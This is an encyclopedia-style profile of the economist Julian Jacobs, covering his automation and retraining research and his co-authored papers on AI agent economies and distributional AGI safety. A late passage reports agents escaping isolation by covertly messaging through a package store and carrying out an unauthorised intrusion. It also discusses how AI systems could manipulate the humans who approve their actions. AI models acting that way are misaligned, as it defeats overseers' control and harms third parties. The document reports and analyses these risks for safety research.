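# Julian Jacobs: from Oxford political economy to Google DeepMind

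## Education, research posts and the move to Google DeepMind

Julian Jacobs is a political economist at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, who studies how automation affects workers and their politics. Political economy is the study of how politics and economic conditions shape each other. *Economic Policy for AGI* (2026), which he wrote with Alex Imas, lists his current title as "Economist and Research Scientist". Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do any task people can routinely do.

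Jacobs has published a survey study and essays on automation and retraining, papers with Nenad Tomašev on economies of AI agents, and policy work with Imas, DeepMind's director of AGI economics. An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as using software or paying for services, to reach a goal. Jacobs did at least some of this work while studying for a DPhil (Oxford's name for a PhD) at the University of Oxford.

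Most public information about Jacobs's career comes from short biographies that employers and publishers printed beside his work. Together they give a fairly full list of his employers but almost no years. People tend not to update such biographies, so a job listed as current may have ended long ago.

### Brown, London and the early jobs

Jacobs took a BA in philosophy, politics and economics at Brown University. He then took an MSc in political science and political economy at the London School of Economics on a Fulbright scholarship, from the US government's international exchange programme. The subjects of both degrees come from *Julian Jacobs*, a biography on the website of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (AIGI), an Oxford research group, which doesn't give his graduation years.

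He also worked for Barack Obama, probably in the private office Obama set up after leaving the presidency rather than in the White House. The employer is listed as "the Office of President Barack Obama" in the AIGI biography and "the Office of Barack Obama" in *Julian Jacobs*, a biography from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank in Washington. The ITIF wording is closer to the private office's name. Both biographies also list the Brookings Institution, a policy research institute in Washington, among his employers. Neither gives dates or a role for either job.

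An undated author note in Dollars & Sense, *Julian Jacobs*, describes Jacobs as a Fulbright Scholar, researcher, public speaker and journalist who writes about inequality in the United States and how digital technology makes it worse. The note seems to belong to this early period, before his doctorate and his work at an AI company, because it mentions neither. This is weak evidence, since an author note may omit such details.

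### The first firm dates

The earliest firm date is 25 April 2024, when the think tank ITIF published an article on AI in health care by Jacobs, then a Google Public Policy Fellow there. Jacobs argued that ageing populations push up the cost of care, and that AI could help with diagnosis, drug development and running health services.

Two more articles followed on 10 and 11 June. In one, Jacobs argued that generative AI might let richer countries bring home and automate the IT work that companies in the Global South do for them, and that existing policies might not be enough to cope. In the other, he reviewed research on large language models and productivity. He found growing evidence of gains, particularly for less productive workers, but said the effect on whole firms and the economy needed more study. The fellowship therefore covered at least the spring and early summer of 2024, though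 its start and end dates are unknown.

ITIF's biography also has a list of places where Jacobs "has worked" outside academia. Besides Brookings and the Obama office, it includes:

- OMFIF, the Official Monetary and Financial Institutions Forum, a think tank concerned with central banking
- University College London
- the Center for AI Safety, a US nonprofit that works on risks from AI
- Google DeepMind

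None of these entries has a date or a job title. The Center for Data Innovation's *Julian Jacobs* has the same list, but its text matches ITIF's word for word, so it adds no independent support.

The notes to *Harnessing AI for Economic Growth While Ensuring Equality with Julian Jacobs* (2025), an episode of the podcast AI, Government, and the Future, introduce Jacobs as a senior economist at OMFIF and a "Public Policy Fellow at Google". The second title is probably a looser name for the ITIF fellowship. The episode is dated 12 March 2025, but it is a rerun. The titles therefore date from the original recording, whenever that was, and don't show that Jacobs still held either post in March 2025.

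### Oxford

Jacobs's doctorate is in Oxford's Department of Politics and International Relations. His starting year is not public, but he had very likely begun by the middle of 2024. ITIF called him a PhD student in comparative political economy without naming the university, and later biographies say he studies the same subject at Oxford.

He has had two connections with the Oxford Martin School, a part of the university that houses research groups. The podcast notes list him as research lead for the "Oxford Group on AI Policy, Artificial Intelligence, Inequality and Society". He is also a "DPhil Affiliate" of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (AIGI). Robert Trager, a social scientist who works on international relations and AI regulation, and Michael Osborne, a specialist in machine learning, lead AIGI. It is unclear whether the group in the podcast notes later became part of AIGI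 or was always separate.

Jacobs's biographies describe his research slightly differently. At the time of the podcast, he was studying how digital technology affects household debt in the United States and whether retraining could work in an automated economy. His ITIF biography includes debt and political polarisation among his interests. AIGI's omits both and lists labour markets, inequality, retraining programmes and political behaviour. If the biographies were written in roughly the order in which they seem to have appeared, Jacobs moved from a broad interest in technology and inequality towards the narrower question of how AI affects jobs. His published work fits that shift, though a few lines of self-description are weak evidence that his interests changed.

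### The link with GovAI

The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) is easy to confuse with AIGI because both have roots in Oxford and Trager has a post at each. GovAI dates its founding to 2018, when Allan Dafoe, then an associate professor at Oxford, started it there. It separated from the university in 2021 and is now an independent nonprofit, while AIGI remains part of Oxford.

The evidence that Jacobs worked for GovAI is one sentence in the AIGI biography, which lists GovAI with DeepMind and Brookings as organisations for which he "has worked on policy and political economy issues". No public record has turned up that gives his role at GovAI, the dates, or a paper he wrote there.

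GovAI's *Annual Report 2023* (2024) lists its researchers' publications, policy advice and articles from January 2023 to March 2024. Jacobs's name is not in the list, but he may still have contributed to some of the work, because many entries name only the first author, followed by "et al." In November 2026, GovAI's *Team* page did not include him among its staff or affiliates. Working at Google DeepMind would not have excluded him, since four of the listed affiliates work there, including Dafoe. Most likely, any formal tie between Jacobs and GovAI had ended by then.

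The little evidence available is consistent with a three-month fellowship. Twice a year, GovAI brings a group of early-career researchers to Oxford, where each carries out one project. It took 24 fellows in 2023 and, according to GovAI's *Annual Report 2024* (2025), 36 in 2024, some of whom went on to Google DeepMind. But Jacobs already listed DeepMind among his employers when he was at ITIF, so his career doesn't follow that path neatly, and no evidence places him in any of the groups. He could just as easily have been a contractor or a co-author on someone else's project.

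Jacobs's ITIF biography lists six employers but not GovAI, so his work there either came later, probably after the spring of 2024, or was too slight to include. GovAI had little capacity in his field before then, having hired its first staff researcher on the effects of labour automation, Sam Manning, in 2023. *Forging a New AGI Social Contract*, the introduction to a series of essays on AI and the economy, lists both Manning and Jacobs as contributors, with affiliations at GovAI and DeepMind respectively.

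### Doctoral student and DeepMind researcher

The clearest proof that Jacobs studied and worked in industry at the same time is the note at the head of his essay *AI & the Retraining Challenge*, which the Windfall Trust republished in its newsletter. The undated note describes him as "an AI Policy Researcher at Google DeepMind and a PhD student at Oxford". The essay dates from 2025 at the earliest, because it uses 2023–24 figures on federal training programmes and discusses a Trump administration plan to merge those programmes, which Congress had yet to decide on.

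The author line of his essay with Imas shows Jacobs's title as of September 2026, but he may not have held that title in July. The essay carries a first publication date of 9 July 2026, yet it appears on the website of the DeepMind Institute, the laboratory's new outlet for essays on AGI. Constantin (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute*, reported the launch on 16 September. The essay page changed again the next day, and the file names of the authors' portraits include the digits 260910, presumably for 10 September 2026.

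| Biography | When it dates from | Doctorate | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| ITIF | Probably spring or summer 2024 | PhD student, no university | "Has worked at" |
| AI, Government, and the Future | Before the rerun of March 2025 | "Political economist" at Oxford | Absent |
| Jacobs, on retraining | 2025 or later | PhD student at Oxford | AI Policy Researcher |
| AIGI | Online in August 2026, perhaps written earlier | Current doctoral candidate | "Has worked" for |
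| Jacobs and Imas | September 2026 | Absent | Economist and Research Scientist |

The ITIF biography is hard to fit into the timeline. If the think tank wrote it while Jacobs was a fellow there, he had already done some work for DeepMind by about the middle of 2024, before the retraining essay listed his title. The biography's phrase "has worked at" can describe a finished job or a current one, so he may have worked at DeepMind temporarily and returned later, or kept some connection throughout. The early work could have been an internship, a contract or a part-time post. It is not known when he became a regular employee or when his title changed from "AI Policy Researcher" to "Economist and Research Scientist".

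The new job title suggests a shift from policy analysis towards economics research. But company titles are imprecise, and Jacobs was already writing about the economics of retraining under the old one.

It is also unclear whether Jacobs has finished the DPhil. AIGI still listed him as a doctoral candidate in August 2026, and no announcement of a completed thesis has come to light. But the AIGI biography may be out of date, and he could have finished without anyone editing it. It listed DeepMind, alongside Brookings, among the places where he "has worked", only a month before DeepMind presented him as a member of staff. The author line at the DeepMind Institute doesn't settle the question because it gives only job titles, for Imas as well as for Jacobs. On the evidence so far, he is a doctoral candidate with a full research title at DeepMind, and it would be a mistake to call him Dr Jacobs.

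## Who loses from automation, and whether retraining helps

In his earliest known study of automation, Jacobs asked whether people in jobs that machines could do held different political views from other workers. Brookings published it on 22 November 2021 as *Automation and the radicalization of America*. Jacobs (2024) reanalyzed the same survey answers with a stricter statistical method in *The artificial intelligence shock and socio-political polarization*, published in Technological Forecasting and Social Change.

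### The survey study

Jacobs used data on 26,311 people who answered the American National Election Survey, a long-running poll on politics, between 1990 and 2016. He matched each person's occupation to the consulting firm McKinsey's estimate of its automation potential, or how much of the work machines could do. He combined the survey questions into 11 indexes, such as support for the media, and compared the average scores of people in jobs with high and low automation potential.

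The table shows the gap between the two groups on six of the indexes. A minus sign means people in the more automatable jobs scored lower.

| Index | Everyone | Black | Hispanic | White | After 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support for the media | −15.8% | −18.40% | −11.11% | −15.30% | −14.44% |
| Political optimism | −6.65% | +15.63% | −2.62% | −9.54% | −12.65% |
| Individualism over obedience | −25.10% | −26.17% | −35.76% | −17.89% | −23.89% |
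| Left-wing economic views | +7.36% | +3.82% | +2.08% | +2.76% | +1.50% |
| Support for globalisation | −8.02% | +13.08% | −9.08% | −12.10% | −8.04% |
| Leaning towards Democrats | +4.42% | +2.67% | +2.69% | −0.73% | −1.11% |

These are differences in index scores, so the first figure doesn't mean that 15.8% fewer people trusted the media. The widest gap is on obedience, which Brookings published under the heading of authoritarian tendencies. People in automatable jobs also leaned slightly towards the Democrats over the whole period, but not after 2000. Jacobs suggested that they had begun to vote on cultural issues instead of economic ones, but a comparison of averages can't test that explanation.

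The 2024 version adds a second measure, the economist Michael Webb's AI-exposure scores, as a proxy for workers whom AI helps. It also replaces the simple comparison with a regression that has fixed effects for year and region. These remove anything that shifted everyone's answers in a particular year or part of the country, so that a national fall in trust, for example, isn't mistaken for an effect of automation. Jacobs found that the likely "losers" from AI were more culturally conservative and further left on economics, while the likely winners were socially liberal and fiscally conservative.

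### Are these the people who will lose?

The "losers" make up about two-thirds of the sample, the share classed as having high automation potential, and include 62% of people with a bachelor's degree. The estimates are also coarse, because the 2024 version sorts all jobs into 22 categories and gives everyone in a category the same automation potential, regardless of their actual tasks. That leaves only 22 different values for 26,311 people.

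Race also accounts for some of the pattern. The gap in left-wing economic views is 7.36% across the whole sample but under 4% within each of the Black, Hispanic and white groups. This is probably because Black and Hispanic people more often work in automatable jobs (75% and 78% of them, against 63% of white people) and lean further left on economics. Fixed effects for year and region don't control for this. The gloomy portrait in the Brookings essay also doesn't fit everyone. Black respondents in automatable jobs were more optimistic about politics and more favourable to globalisation than other Black respondents.

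Even a perfect version of the comparison would show only a correlation between people's jobs and their political views. People's politics may influence which jobs they take, or schooling or where they grew up may shape both. The survey mostly has new respondents each time, so it can't show anyone becoming more radical after a machine took over their work, as "radicalization" in the title implies.

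The answers also stop in 2016, six years before ChatGPT. For the AI of that period, Jacobs's list of winners and losers looks about right. *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*, a study of local labour markets across the United States, found that AI adoption cut employment most among low-skill and production workers, while people at the top of the wage scale and in technical occupations gained. Language models threaten different work, so some of the people he classed as winners in his 2024 article could now lose out. In his essay on the retraining challenge, Jacobs put the greatest near-term risk on jobs that are done almost entirely on a computer and where occasional mistakes aren't catastrophic, such as remote customer service and the jobs graduates seek at consultancies, law firms and content agencies.

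Researchers disagree about whether that has started. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market is still in the first inning* describes two conflicting results from 2025. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen used detailed payroll records and found that employment fell more for young workers in occupations with higher AI exposure. Eckhardt and Goldschlag used a smaller public survey and found that unemployment rose less in the more exposed occupations.

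The politics may differ as well. *The Political Economy of Artificial Intelligence* reports that in Western Europe, workers more exposed to AI are less supportive of redistribution, the left and the populist right, and more supportive of the mainstream right. That agrees with what Jacobs found about the winners from automation. But the paper's explanation is that these workers expect AI to raise their wages, and they could change their minds if it takes their jobs. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* reports experiments in several countries in which political messages about AI shifted people's policy preferences but made them less willing to take political action and less inclined to back extreme petitions. Reading a message is very different from losing a job, so this is only mild evidence against Jacobs's fear of radicalisation.

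### The trials of retraining

If people lose their jobs to automation, the standard proposal is to retrain them. Jacobs argued against relying on retraining in two essays, *AI labor displacement and the limits of worker retraining* (2025) for Brookings and another on the retraining challenge for AI Policy Perspectives.

The United States has tried retraining as an answer to automation before. The Manpower Development and Training Act of 1962 trained 1.9 million people over about a decade, typically men as welders and mechanics and women as clerks. The Job Training Partnership Act (JTPA) of 1982 gave control to local organisations and focused on poor and disadvantaged people. The Workforce Investment Act (WIA) of 1998 opened services to everyone, and the Workforce Innovation and Opportunity Act (WIOA) of 2014 streamlined the system, which is still in place.

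It is hard to know whether any of this worked, because people choose to enrol, and those who do may be more determined than those who don't and might have found work anyway. A randomised trial avoids this problem by using a lottery to decide who may join. The JTPA trial randomly assigned more than 20,000 applicants at 16 sites between 1987 and 1989, then followed their earnings.

Jacobs summarises the trial's result as no statistically significant improvement in employment rates, employment duration or earnings, and adds for Brookings that any gains were generally short-lived. This isn't quite right, because adults and out-of-school youths did very differently when Bloom, Orr and colleagues (1997) analysed them separately in *The Benefits and Costs of JTPA Title II-A Programs*. *Young Dropouts Benefit Little From J.T.P.A., Study Finds* (Olson, 1994) reported that adults' gains over 30 months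 exceeded the cost of the training. *Job Training Partnership Act* (1996), by the General Accounting Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, used Social Security records to follow participants' earnings for five years.

| Group | Gain over 30 months (Olson) | Years with significantly higher earnings (GAO) | Earnings gap in year five (GAO) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult women | 15%, or $1,837 | First four | About $400, not significant |
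| Adult men | 8%, or $1,599 | First three | $300 to $500, not significant |
| Young men | None | None | About $800, not significant |
| Young women | None | None | About $200, not significant |

Jacobs's summary fits the results for young people and for the fifth year. It doesn't fit adult women, whose earnings were significantly higher at 18 and 30 months in the original trial. The fit is less clear for men, whose gain wasn't significant in that trial, but GAO found a gain in the first three years of its own data.

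"Short-lived" is doubtful too. The adults' advantage in the fifth year was about as large in dollars as before, but GAO could no longer rule out chance. The young men's gap of $800 wasn't statistically significant either, which shows how imprecise these yearly figures are. The Labor Department similarly objected at the time to GAO's reliance on significance tests for one group in one year, but GAO stood by its conclusions.

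The trial probably understates what training did for those who took it, since some people who won the lottery never enrolled and many who lost it found training elsewhere. However, the sites were not randomly selected, and GAO warned that they might not represent the country, though Jacobs calls the sample representative. The results suggest that a cheap programme, lasting three to four months and costing about $2,400 per person, raised poor adults' earnings by a few hundred dollars a year and had no detectable effect for the young. That is a modest success for the money, but far too little to replace a lost middle-class salary, so the correction weakens Jacobs's wider argument less than it might seem.

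His case is stronger on the later programmes. A national randomised evaluation of WIA found that intensive one-to-one career counselling improved employment and earnings, but that offering training as well had produced no added benefit 30 months after people enrolled. Abt Associates' earlier report, *How to Help More Americans Get Jobs and Earn More*, noted that training hadn't raised earnings after 15 months, perhaps because people had only just left the classroom, and that it would need to show strong gains later to justify its expense. Jacobs reports that it didn't show them, though he calls the evidence inconclusive.

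Official statistics for the current system look better, with 70% of participants employed in the second and fourth quarters after leaving. But the statistics have no control group, so nobody knows how many would have found work without help. Jacobs also cites research by David Deming and colleagues that found about 40% of WIOA trainees were preparing for low-wage support jobs. Nursing assistant, one of the most common jobs trainees prepare for, pays less than $25,000 a year.

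Trade Adjustment Assistance retrains people who lose their jobs to imports or outsourcing. It is the closest of the three to what an AI programme would have to do, because its participants had been in steady work. A 2012 evaluation matched them with similar displaced workers outside the programme. Participants were less likely to have a job in the first two years, presumably because they were in class instead of looking for one. After four years they still worked less and earned slightly less. But matching can only account for characteristics in the data, and participants may have had worse prospects to begin with.

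### Why retraining might fail even if someone ran it well

Jacobs also has three reasons to doubt that retraining helps, none of which depends on past programmes. The most important is that there may be too few good jobs. Displaced workers can usually find a job, but they want one as secure and well paid as their last, and past waves of technology have reduced the supply of such jobs for years at a time. When Chinese imports closed American factories, many laid-off workers became cashiers or security guards. Retraining changes who gets the good jobs, but it may not create more of them.

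Even a free course can cost a worker months of wages, which someone with no savings can't easily give up for training that may not pay off. Older workers near retirement have little time to earn the money back. Many participants in US programmes are also dealing with homelessness, a criminal record or raising children alone, and training doesn't solve those problems. The current system also makes choosing a course difficult, with about 7,000 approved providers and 75,000 programmes.

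His remaining objection is that nobody knows what to train people for. According to Jacobs, workers very often retrain from one automatable occupation into another, and AI makes it harder to forecast which jobs to train for. He calls estimates of automation potential "highly speculative" because an employer may be unable or unwilling to automate a job that a machine could do. The warning is sensible, but it applies equally to his own survey study, which uses such estimates to identify the losers.

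### The case for retraining

The best results come from sector-based programmes, in which training organisations work with employers in a particular industry to design courses for jobs those employers need to fill. This partly addresses the forecasting problem. Jacobs accepts the results in both essays but describes them more warmly in one. For Brookings he called the evidence "overwhelmingly positive", while in the other essay he calls it "nascent" and says it comes from randomised trials that typically included a few thousand people. In both he doubts that the gains would carry over to other places and industries. He also returns to the shortage of good jobs, because better training won't turn an employer's 50 vacancies into 500.

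*How Retrainable Are AI-Exposed Workers?* (Hyman, Lahey and colleagues, 2025) appeared three months after the Brookings essay. It used records of more than 1.6 million spells of training under WIA and WIOA between 2012 and 2023. The study matched trainees from AI-exposed occupations, such as customer service representatives, cashiers and office clerks, with similar people who had received only job-search help. In the three quarters after leaving the program, the trainees earned about $1,470 more per quarter, or roughly 14%.

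Gains were about 25% smaller for trainees from jobs more exposed to AI than for those from less exposed jobs. They were also smaller, at about $1,040 per quarter, for people who trained for occupations heavily exposed to AI. So the workers who did best were generally moving into occupations less exposed to AI.

This is the most serious challenge to Jacobs's position, because it concerns the same public system that he says has failed. But caseworkers decided who got training and may have picked the applicants most likely to succeed. Hyman and colleagues answer that trainees and their matches had similar earnings beforehand, even though the matching didn't use earnings. That is reassuring but can't rule out differences in motivation. Only 22% of the training records included the necessary occupation codes. The main analysis covers only people who had found work again, although including the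 rest barely changed the result. Three quarters is also a short time over which to judge retraining.

The gains came largely from the latest years in the data, when employers were desperate for staff. Hyman and colleagues think that a training certificate counts for more when firms have to hire people they would normally pass over. This might explain part of the conflict with the WIA trial. The Heritage Foundation's *Federal Job Training Fails Again* complains that the government didn't award the contract for that trial until George W. Bush was about to leave office, which means it took place after the financial crisis, when jobs were much scarcer. If so, retraining works well only when workers are in demand, which they wouldn't be during mass displacement by AI.

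### What would settle it

Jacobs would keep retraining, and proposes that AI companies help governments forecast which jobs will shrink or grow, using tests of what AI can do, records of how people use chatbots, and job advertisements. He would also try AI tutors and courses that mix online and in-person teaching, and run randomised trials on people who have lost work to technology, a group researchers have hardly studied. More radically, he suggests that training could prepare people for community life as well as employment, and that governments should question whether benefits ought to depend on having a job. That last idea is a step towards the income support he later proposed.

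A useful trial would recruit people who had lost their jobs to AI and randomly assign them to three groups. One would get sector-based training, another the ordinary training voucher, and the third only help with their job search. The trial would need to track their pay for at least five years and be large enough to report separate results for men, women, younger workers and older workers, since the JTPA result varies so much by group. It would also have to include places with many job vacancies and places with few.

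Even that wouldn't answer Jacobs's point about the number of good jobs, because a trainee who gets one may have taken it in place of someone else. To test this, researchers would have to offer training to most job-seekers in some towns and very few in others, again by lottery, and then compare the people who got no training. If they did worse in the towns where many of their neighbours were trained, at least some of the trainees' gains came at their expense.

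## Work with Nenad Tomašev on economies of AI agents

In 2025 Jacobs co-wrote two papers on what could happen when large numbers of AI agents trade and work with one another. Nenad Tomašev, a machine-learning researcher at Google DeepMind, was the first author of both. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, September 2025) describes how agents might form an economy of their own. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, December 2025) considers whether AGI could first appear in a network of agents, and how to make such a network safe.

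Matija Franklin and Simon Osindero also worked on both papers. Franklin is a behavioural scientist who has written about when a group counts as an agent in its own right, and Osindero is a machine-learning researcher. Three others worked only on the September paper: Joel Leibo, who studies how learning agents cooperate and compete; William Cunningham, a psychologist at the University of Toronto and DeepMind; and Iason Gabriel, a philosopher. Sébastien Krier, who leads DeepMind's frontier policy development team, joined for the December paper. He also wrote *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, a personal essay on AI agents that bargain on people's behalf.

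It isn't clear which parts Jacobs wrote, so it is safest to credit the ideas to the whole group. *Virtual Agent Economies* cites his 2025 essay on the limits of retraining when it recommends that governments combine training with a stronger safety net, possibly including a negative income tax. Such a tax pays people below a set income and reduces the payment as they earn more.

### An economy nobody planned

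Tomašev and colleagues use the terms "sandbox economy" and virtual agent economy for a set of linked digital markets in which AI agents make deals with one another. For example, if two people's AI assistants tried to book the same holiday accommodation for the same date, they could bid for it in virtual currency. The assistant that gave way would receive some of the other's currency, which it could spend later on something its user cared about more.

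They classify these economies by origin and by permeability. People may build an agent economy on purpose, or it may grow unplanned as businesses and households adopt agents. Permeability is how much the agent and human economies can affect each other. A laboratory test with play money is planned and almost impermeable. Agents that shop with their owners' bank cards are part of an unplanned and highly permeable economy. They acknowledge that at this extreme, the "agent economy" is just agents taking part in the ordinary one.

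They expect the unplanned, open kind of agent economy by default because no single company or government controls permeability. A firm that kept its agents away from real money might lose customers to firms that didn't, and its restraint would barely change how open the whole system was. To close the system off, many parties would have to agree, which is hard to achieve. The argument is reasonable, but the authors treat it as a starting assumption and don't measure how much agents already trade.

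One danger of an open agent economy is a crash that happens before people can react, like the "flash crash" in share prices in 2010, which researchers often blame on automated trading. Such a crash could spread to ordinary businesses. But Jacobs, Tomašev and their co-authors suggest that the biggest challenge may be job losses and the resulting inequality. Agents could take over work such as accounting and customer service, while most of the gains go to owners of capital and a few highly skilled workers. Richer people and companies could also afford better agents, and early studies suggest that more capable assistants negotiate better deals for their users.

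One remedy for unequal bargaining power in "Virtual Agent Economies" comes from the philosopher Ronald Dworkin. Every user would get the same amount of virtual currency, and their agents would bid for shared resources such as computing power. The result would be fair if no user preferred what someone else ended up with, including unspent currency. But the paper concedes that a better agent might bid more cleverly, so equal budgets wouldn't guarantee equal treatment, and that people without agents would need some other protection.

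They propose limiting the agent economy's connections to the human economy, for example by controlling how people exchange agent currency for ordinary money. They wouldn't seal it completely, because a market that couldn't affect anything outside it would be useless. They would begin with small trials, such as managing a university campus's energy grid.

### AGI as a patchwork

*Distributional AGI Safety* starts from the observation that AI skills are uneven. A model may reason at PhD level on a hard problem and fail at an easy one. Agents also differ in their tools and scaffolding, the software around a model that guides how it works, so one agent may be able to do what another can't. Shared technical standards, such as Anthropic's Model Context Protocol and Google's Agent2Agent, let agents find tools and pass work to each other. If a network could routinely handle tasks beyond any of its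 members, across a wide enough range of subjects, it would have what the authors call patchwork AGI, general intelligence that no single agent has.

They illustrate the idea with a financial report:

- Agent A takes the request and divides up the work.
- Agent B searches for market news and company filings.
- Agent C extracts figures such as revenue and net income from the filings.
- Agent D writes and runs code to analyse the trends.
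- Agent A combines the results into a summary.

In the example, none of the four can produce the report alone. The example explains delegation well but is a weak illustration of AGI, because one model that can search, read documents and run code can now do all four jobs.

Tomašev and colleagues argue that the best general model is too expensive for most tasks. Businesses often choose a cheaper model that is good enough, which creates demand for many specialised agents and for software that sends each task to the right one. Even if the best models became much cheaper, specialised agents might still cost slightly less. The researchers conclude that AGI might be a "state of affairs", a mature economy of agents, rather than a single system.

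That is a good reason to expect many agents, but it doesn't show that general ability would appear among them first. A company could first build a general model that was too expensive for everyday use. That model would still be AGI, even though cheap specialists would do most of the world's work.

Jacobs and his co-authors credit the idea of general ability spread across many services to Eric Drexler, who argued in 2019 that superintelligent abilities would more likely come from many limited AI services than from one agent. They add a plan for safety, which they think is urgent because it might not be clear when a patchwork has arrived. It could emerge gradually, or suddenly if someone introduced better software for dividing up tasks. They also warn of "hyper-adoption", in which agents become so easy to deploy that the network grows faster than the safeguards. People could be part of the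 patchwork too, if agents set the goals and hired humans only for narrow tasks.

### Four layers of protection

The authors doubt that any one safeguard would be enough, so they propose four layers.

| Layer | Purpose | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Market design | Set the rules under which agents trade | Limited access to the outside world, automatic halts, deposits that agents lose for bad conduct |
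| Baseline agent safety | Set a minimum standard for every agent | Resistance to malicious prompts, a reliable way to shut the agent down, records of its decisions |
| Monitoring and oversight | Find and stop new problems as they develop | Live tracking of risks, trained human overseers, searches for groups of agents that are becoming unusually powerful |
| Regulation | Bring in outside authority | Legal liability, compulsory insurance, taxes on dangerous concentrations of computing power |

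An agent that passed its entry tests and then misbehaved might still trigger an automatic halt, and its owner would be legally responsible for the damage. The authors point out that these layers work best if they fail for different reasons. That may be hard to achieve if most of the agents, and the AI systems that watch them, run on the same few models, because one flaw could then defeat several layers at once. Someone also has to run the identity register and other shared infrastructure, and the authors worry that powerful people, or the agents themselves, could take control of it.

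The market rules include charges for harm that agents do to others. Economists call this a Pigouvian tax. It makes polluters pay for the damage they cause, so they can no longer profit by ignoring it. The paper's example is a shared database that agents search for information. An agent that fills it with repetitive text makes everyone else's searches less accurate and more expensive. The database would compare each new entry with those already verified and charge more for one that was, say, 95% redundant.

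The paper doesn't give prices, so these numbers are illustrative. Suppose an agent earns 1 cent for every entry it adds, and a completely redundant entry costs other users 2 cents. The database charges the agent 2 cents times the share of the entry that is redundant.

| 1,000 entries, each | Agent earns | Fee | Agent's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% redundant | $10 | $19 | −$9 |
| 5% redundant | $10 | $1 | $9 |

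Without the fee, either agent would make $10, and the repetitive one would cost everybody else $19. The fee makes adding repetitive entries unprofitable.

Setting the fee is difficult. Someone has to estimate the 2 cents, and similarity is a poor guide to value. An invented claim may attract a low fee because it resembles nothing in the database, unless someone checks it, while an independent confirmation of an important result would attract a high one. The paper acknowledges that redundancy is sometimes useful and that different problems would need different measures of the value of information.

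They have more serious doubts about keeping agents separate from the outside world. An agent market is valuable because it can affect real things, but every connection that allows this is also a way for something dangerous to get out. They call this the "leakage problem" and don't claim to have solved it. They also don't trust human approval of important actions to be enough, because a highly capable system could manipulate the people checking it or give them more decisions than they could review.

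Both worries now look justified. *Organizing Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026) describes an incident during cybersecurity evaluations in July 2026. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated discovered a shared store of software packages and used it as a message board. They exchanged 70,000 messages, and 700 of the agents took part in an unauthorised intrusion into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Overseers can watch only the channels they know about, so the incident also weakens the suggestion in Jacobs's work with Tomašev that a network of agents may be easier to govern than a single AGI because overseers can watch its transactions.

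### Uptake inside and outside Google

The economics blog Marginal Revolution introduced *Virtual Agent Economies* to its readers in the month it came out, in a post titled *Summary of a new DeepMind paper* (2025). Both papers belong to an existing line of research and cite Hadfield and Koh's *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025), which surveys how agents might change markets and organisations and what institutions they would need.

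Outside DeepMind, people with a financial interest have taken up the idea of patchwork AGI. Ruan (2026), in *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract*, uses it to argue for a blockchain system to govern agents. Ruan works for the NetX Foundation, whose system has its own cryptocurrency token. Tomašev and colleagues say only that AGI may first appear as a patchwork, and that the possibility deserves serious attention, but Ruan writes that they think this is "more likely".

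Colleagues at Google have developed similar ideas. In *Artificial symbiotic intelligence*, Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika (2026) argue that AGI may arrive through societies of agents that can do more together than any one model. In *What comes after AGI?*, Genewein (2026) lists better coordination between agents as one of four routes from AGI to superintelligence, alongside larger models, new technical approaches and AI that improves itself. Genewein's routes begin once AGI exists, so they don't support the claim that a patchwork would come first.

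### Why one model might get there first

Alternatively, a single developer might build a general model before any network of weaker agents becomes generally capable. The essay *Your Left Brain Doesn't Trade With Your Right* supports this view by arguing that AI models can almost be ranked in a single line, with the leading companies' models the best at virtually everything. If so, there is little to gain from assembling specialists, because the model that is best at law is probably also among the best at medicine and programming.

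*Distributional AGI Safety* relies on the opposite view, and some of its evidence is out of date. It says that most models had a "time horizon" of less than three hours on software tasks, meaning that they completed about half of the tasks that take a person that long. By December 2026 the leading models often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. A revised version of the paper that cites work from 2026 still includes the earlier claim. Being able to complete longer tasks doesn't make a model good at everything, but it weakens the argument that individual agents are too limited to become general on their own.

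Experiments also suggest that adding agents helps less as models improve. In *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) compared single agents with teams in 260 configurations, using the same tasks, tools and computing budget. How well one agent did alone best predicted whether a team would help. Once a single agent performed above a certain level, adding more agents was unlikely to improve the result. This rule was right for 94% of configurations in a further test on two programming benchmarks. Kim and colleagues present it as a practical guide rather than a universal law, and their broader statistical model explained only about 37% of the variation.

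Another obstacle is that the agents in a patchwork nobody designed would have to organise themselves. The patchwork depends on the group recognising its experts and using them well. Pappu, El and colleagues studied teams without fixed roles or procedures in *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* and concluded that working in a team held the most expert agents back.

Market rules might help with this. *Building an Economy of AI Minds*, from Harvard's Kempner Institute, describes a marketplace where agents bid for the chance to act and gain or lose virtual money according to their contribution. The agents gradually specialised in areas such as mathematics, finance and hardware design. That is encouraging for Tomašev and colleagues' approach, but one team designed the whole market, whereas agents on the open internet would have many owners with conflicting aims.

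### Ten thousand agents and no market

An impressive case of agents working together came in September 2026. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) explains how the company's agents solved a famous problem about the equations of fluid flow. The successful group had about 10,000 agents running at once. They sent 2.7 million messages and found the proof after about 88 hours.

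This is strong evidence that a large group of agents can achieve something extraordinary. It also shows a limit of Kim and colleagues' experiment, because a fixed computing budget leaves out one of the main advantages of a team. The Navier–Stokes work used about 130 billion tokens, the small pieces of text that models write. A single agent would have had to write roughly 400,000 tokens a second to match that in the same time.

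But OpenAI ran all the agents on its own internal model, which was already much more capable than its public ones. Staff gave groups different versions of the problem, moved agents over from other problems when this one looked promising, and passed the most useful ideas between groups. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* also describes the agents as working under the direction of OpenAI's mathematicians. The agents had no separate owners and bought nothing from each other, so the group was not a patchwork of specialists from an open market. If anything, the result favours the view that one developer's model gets there first, though it may need thousands of copies.

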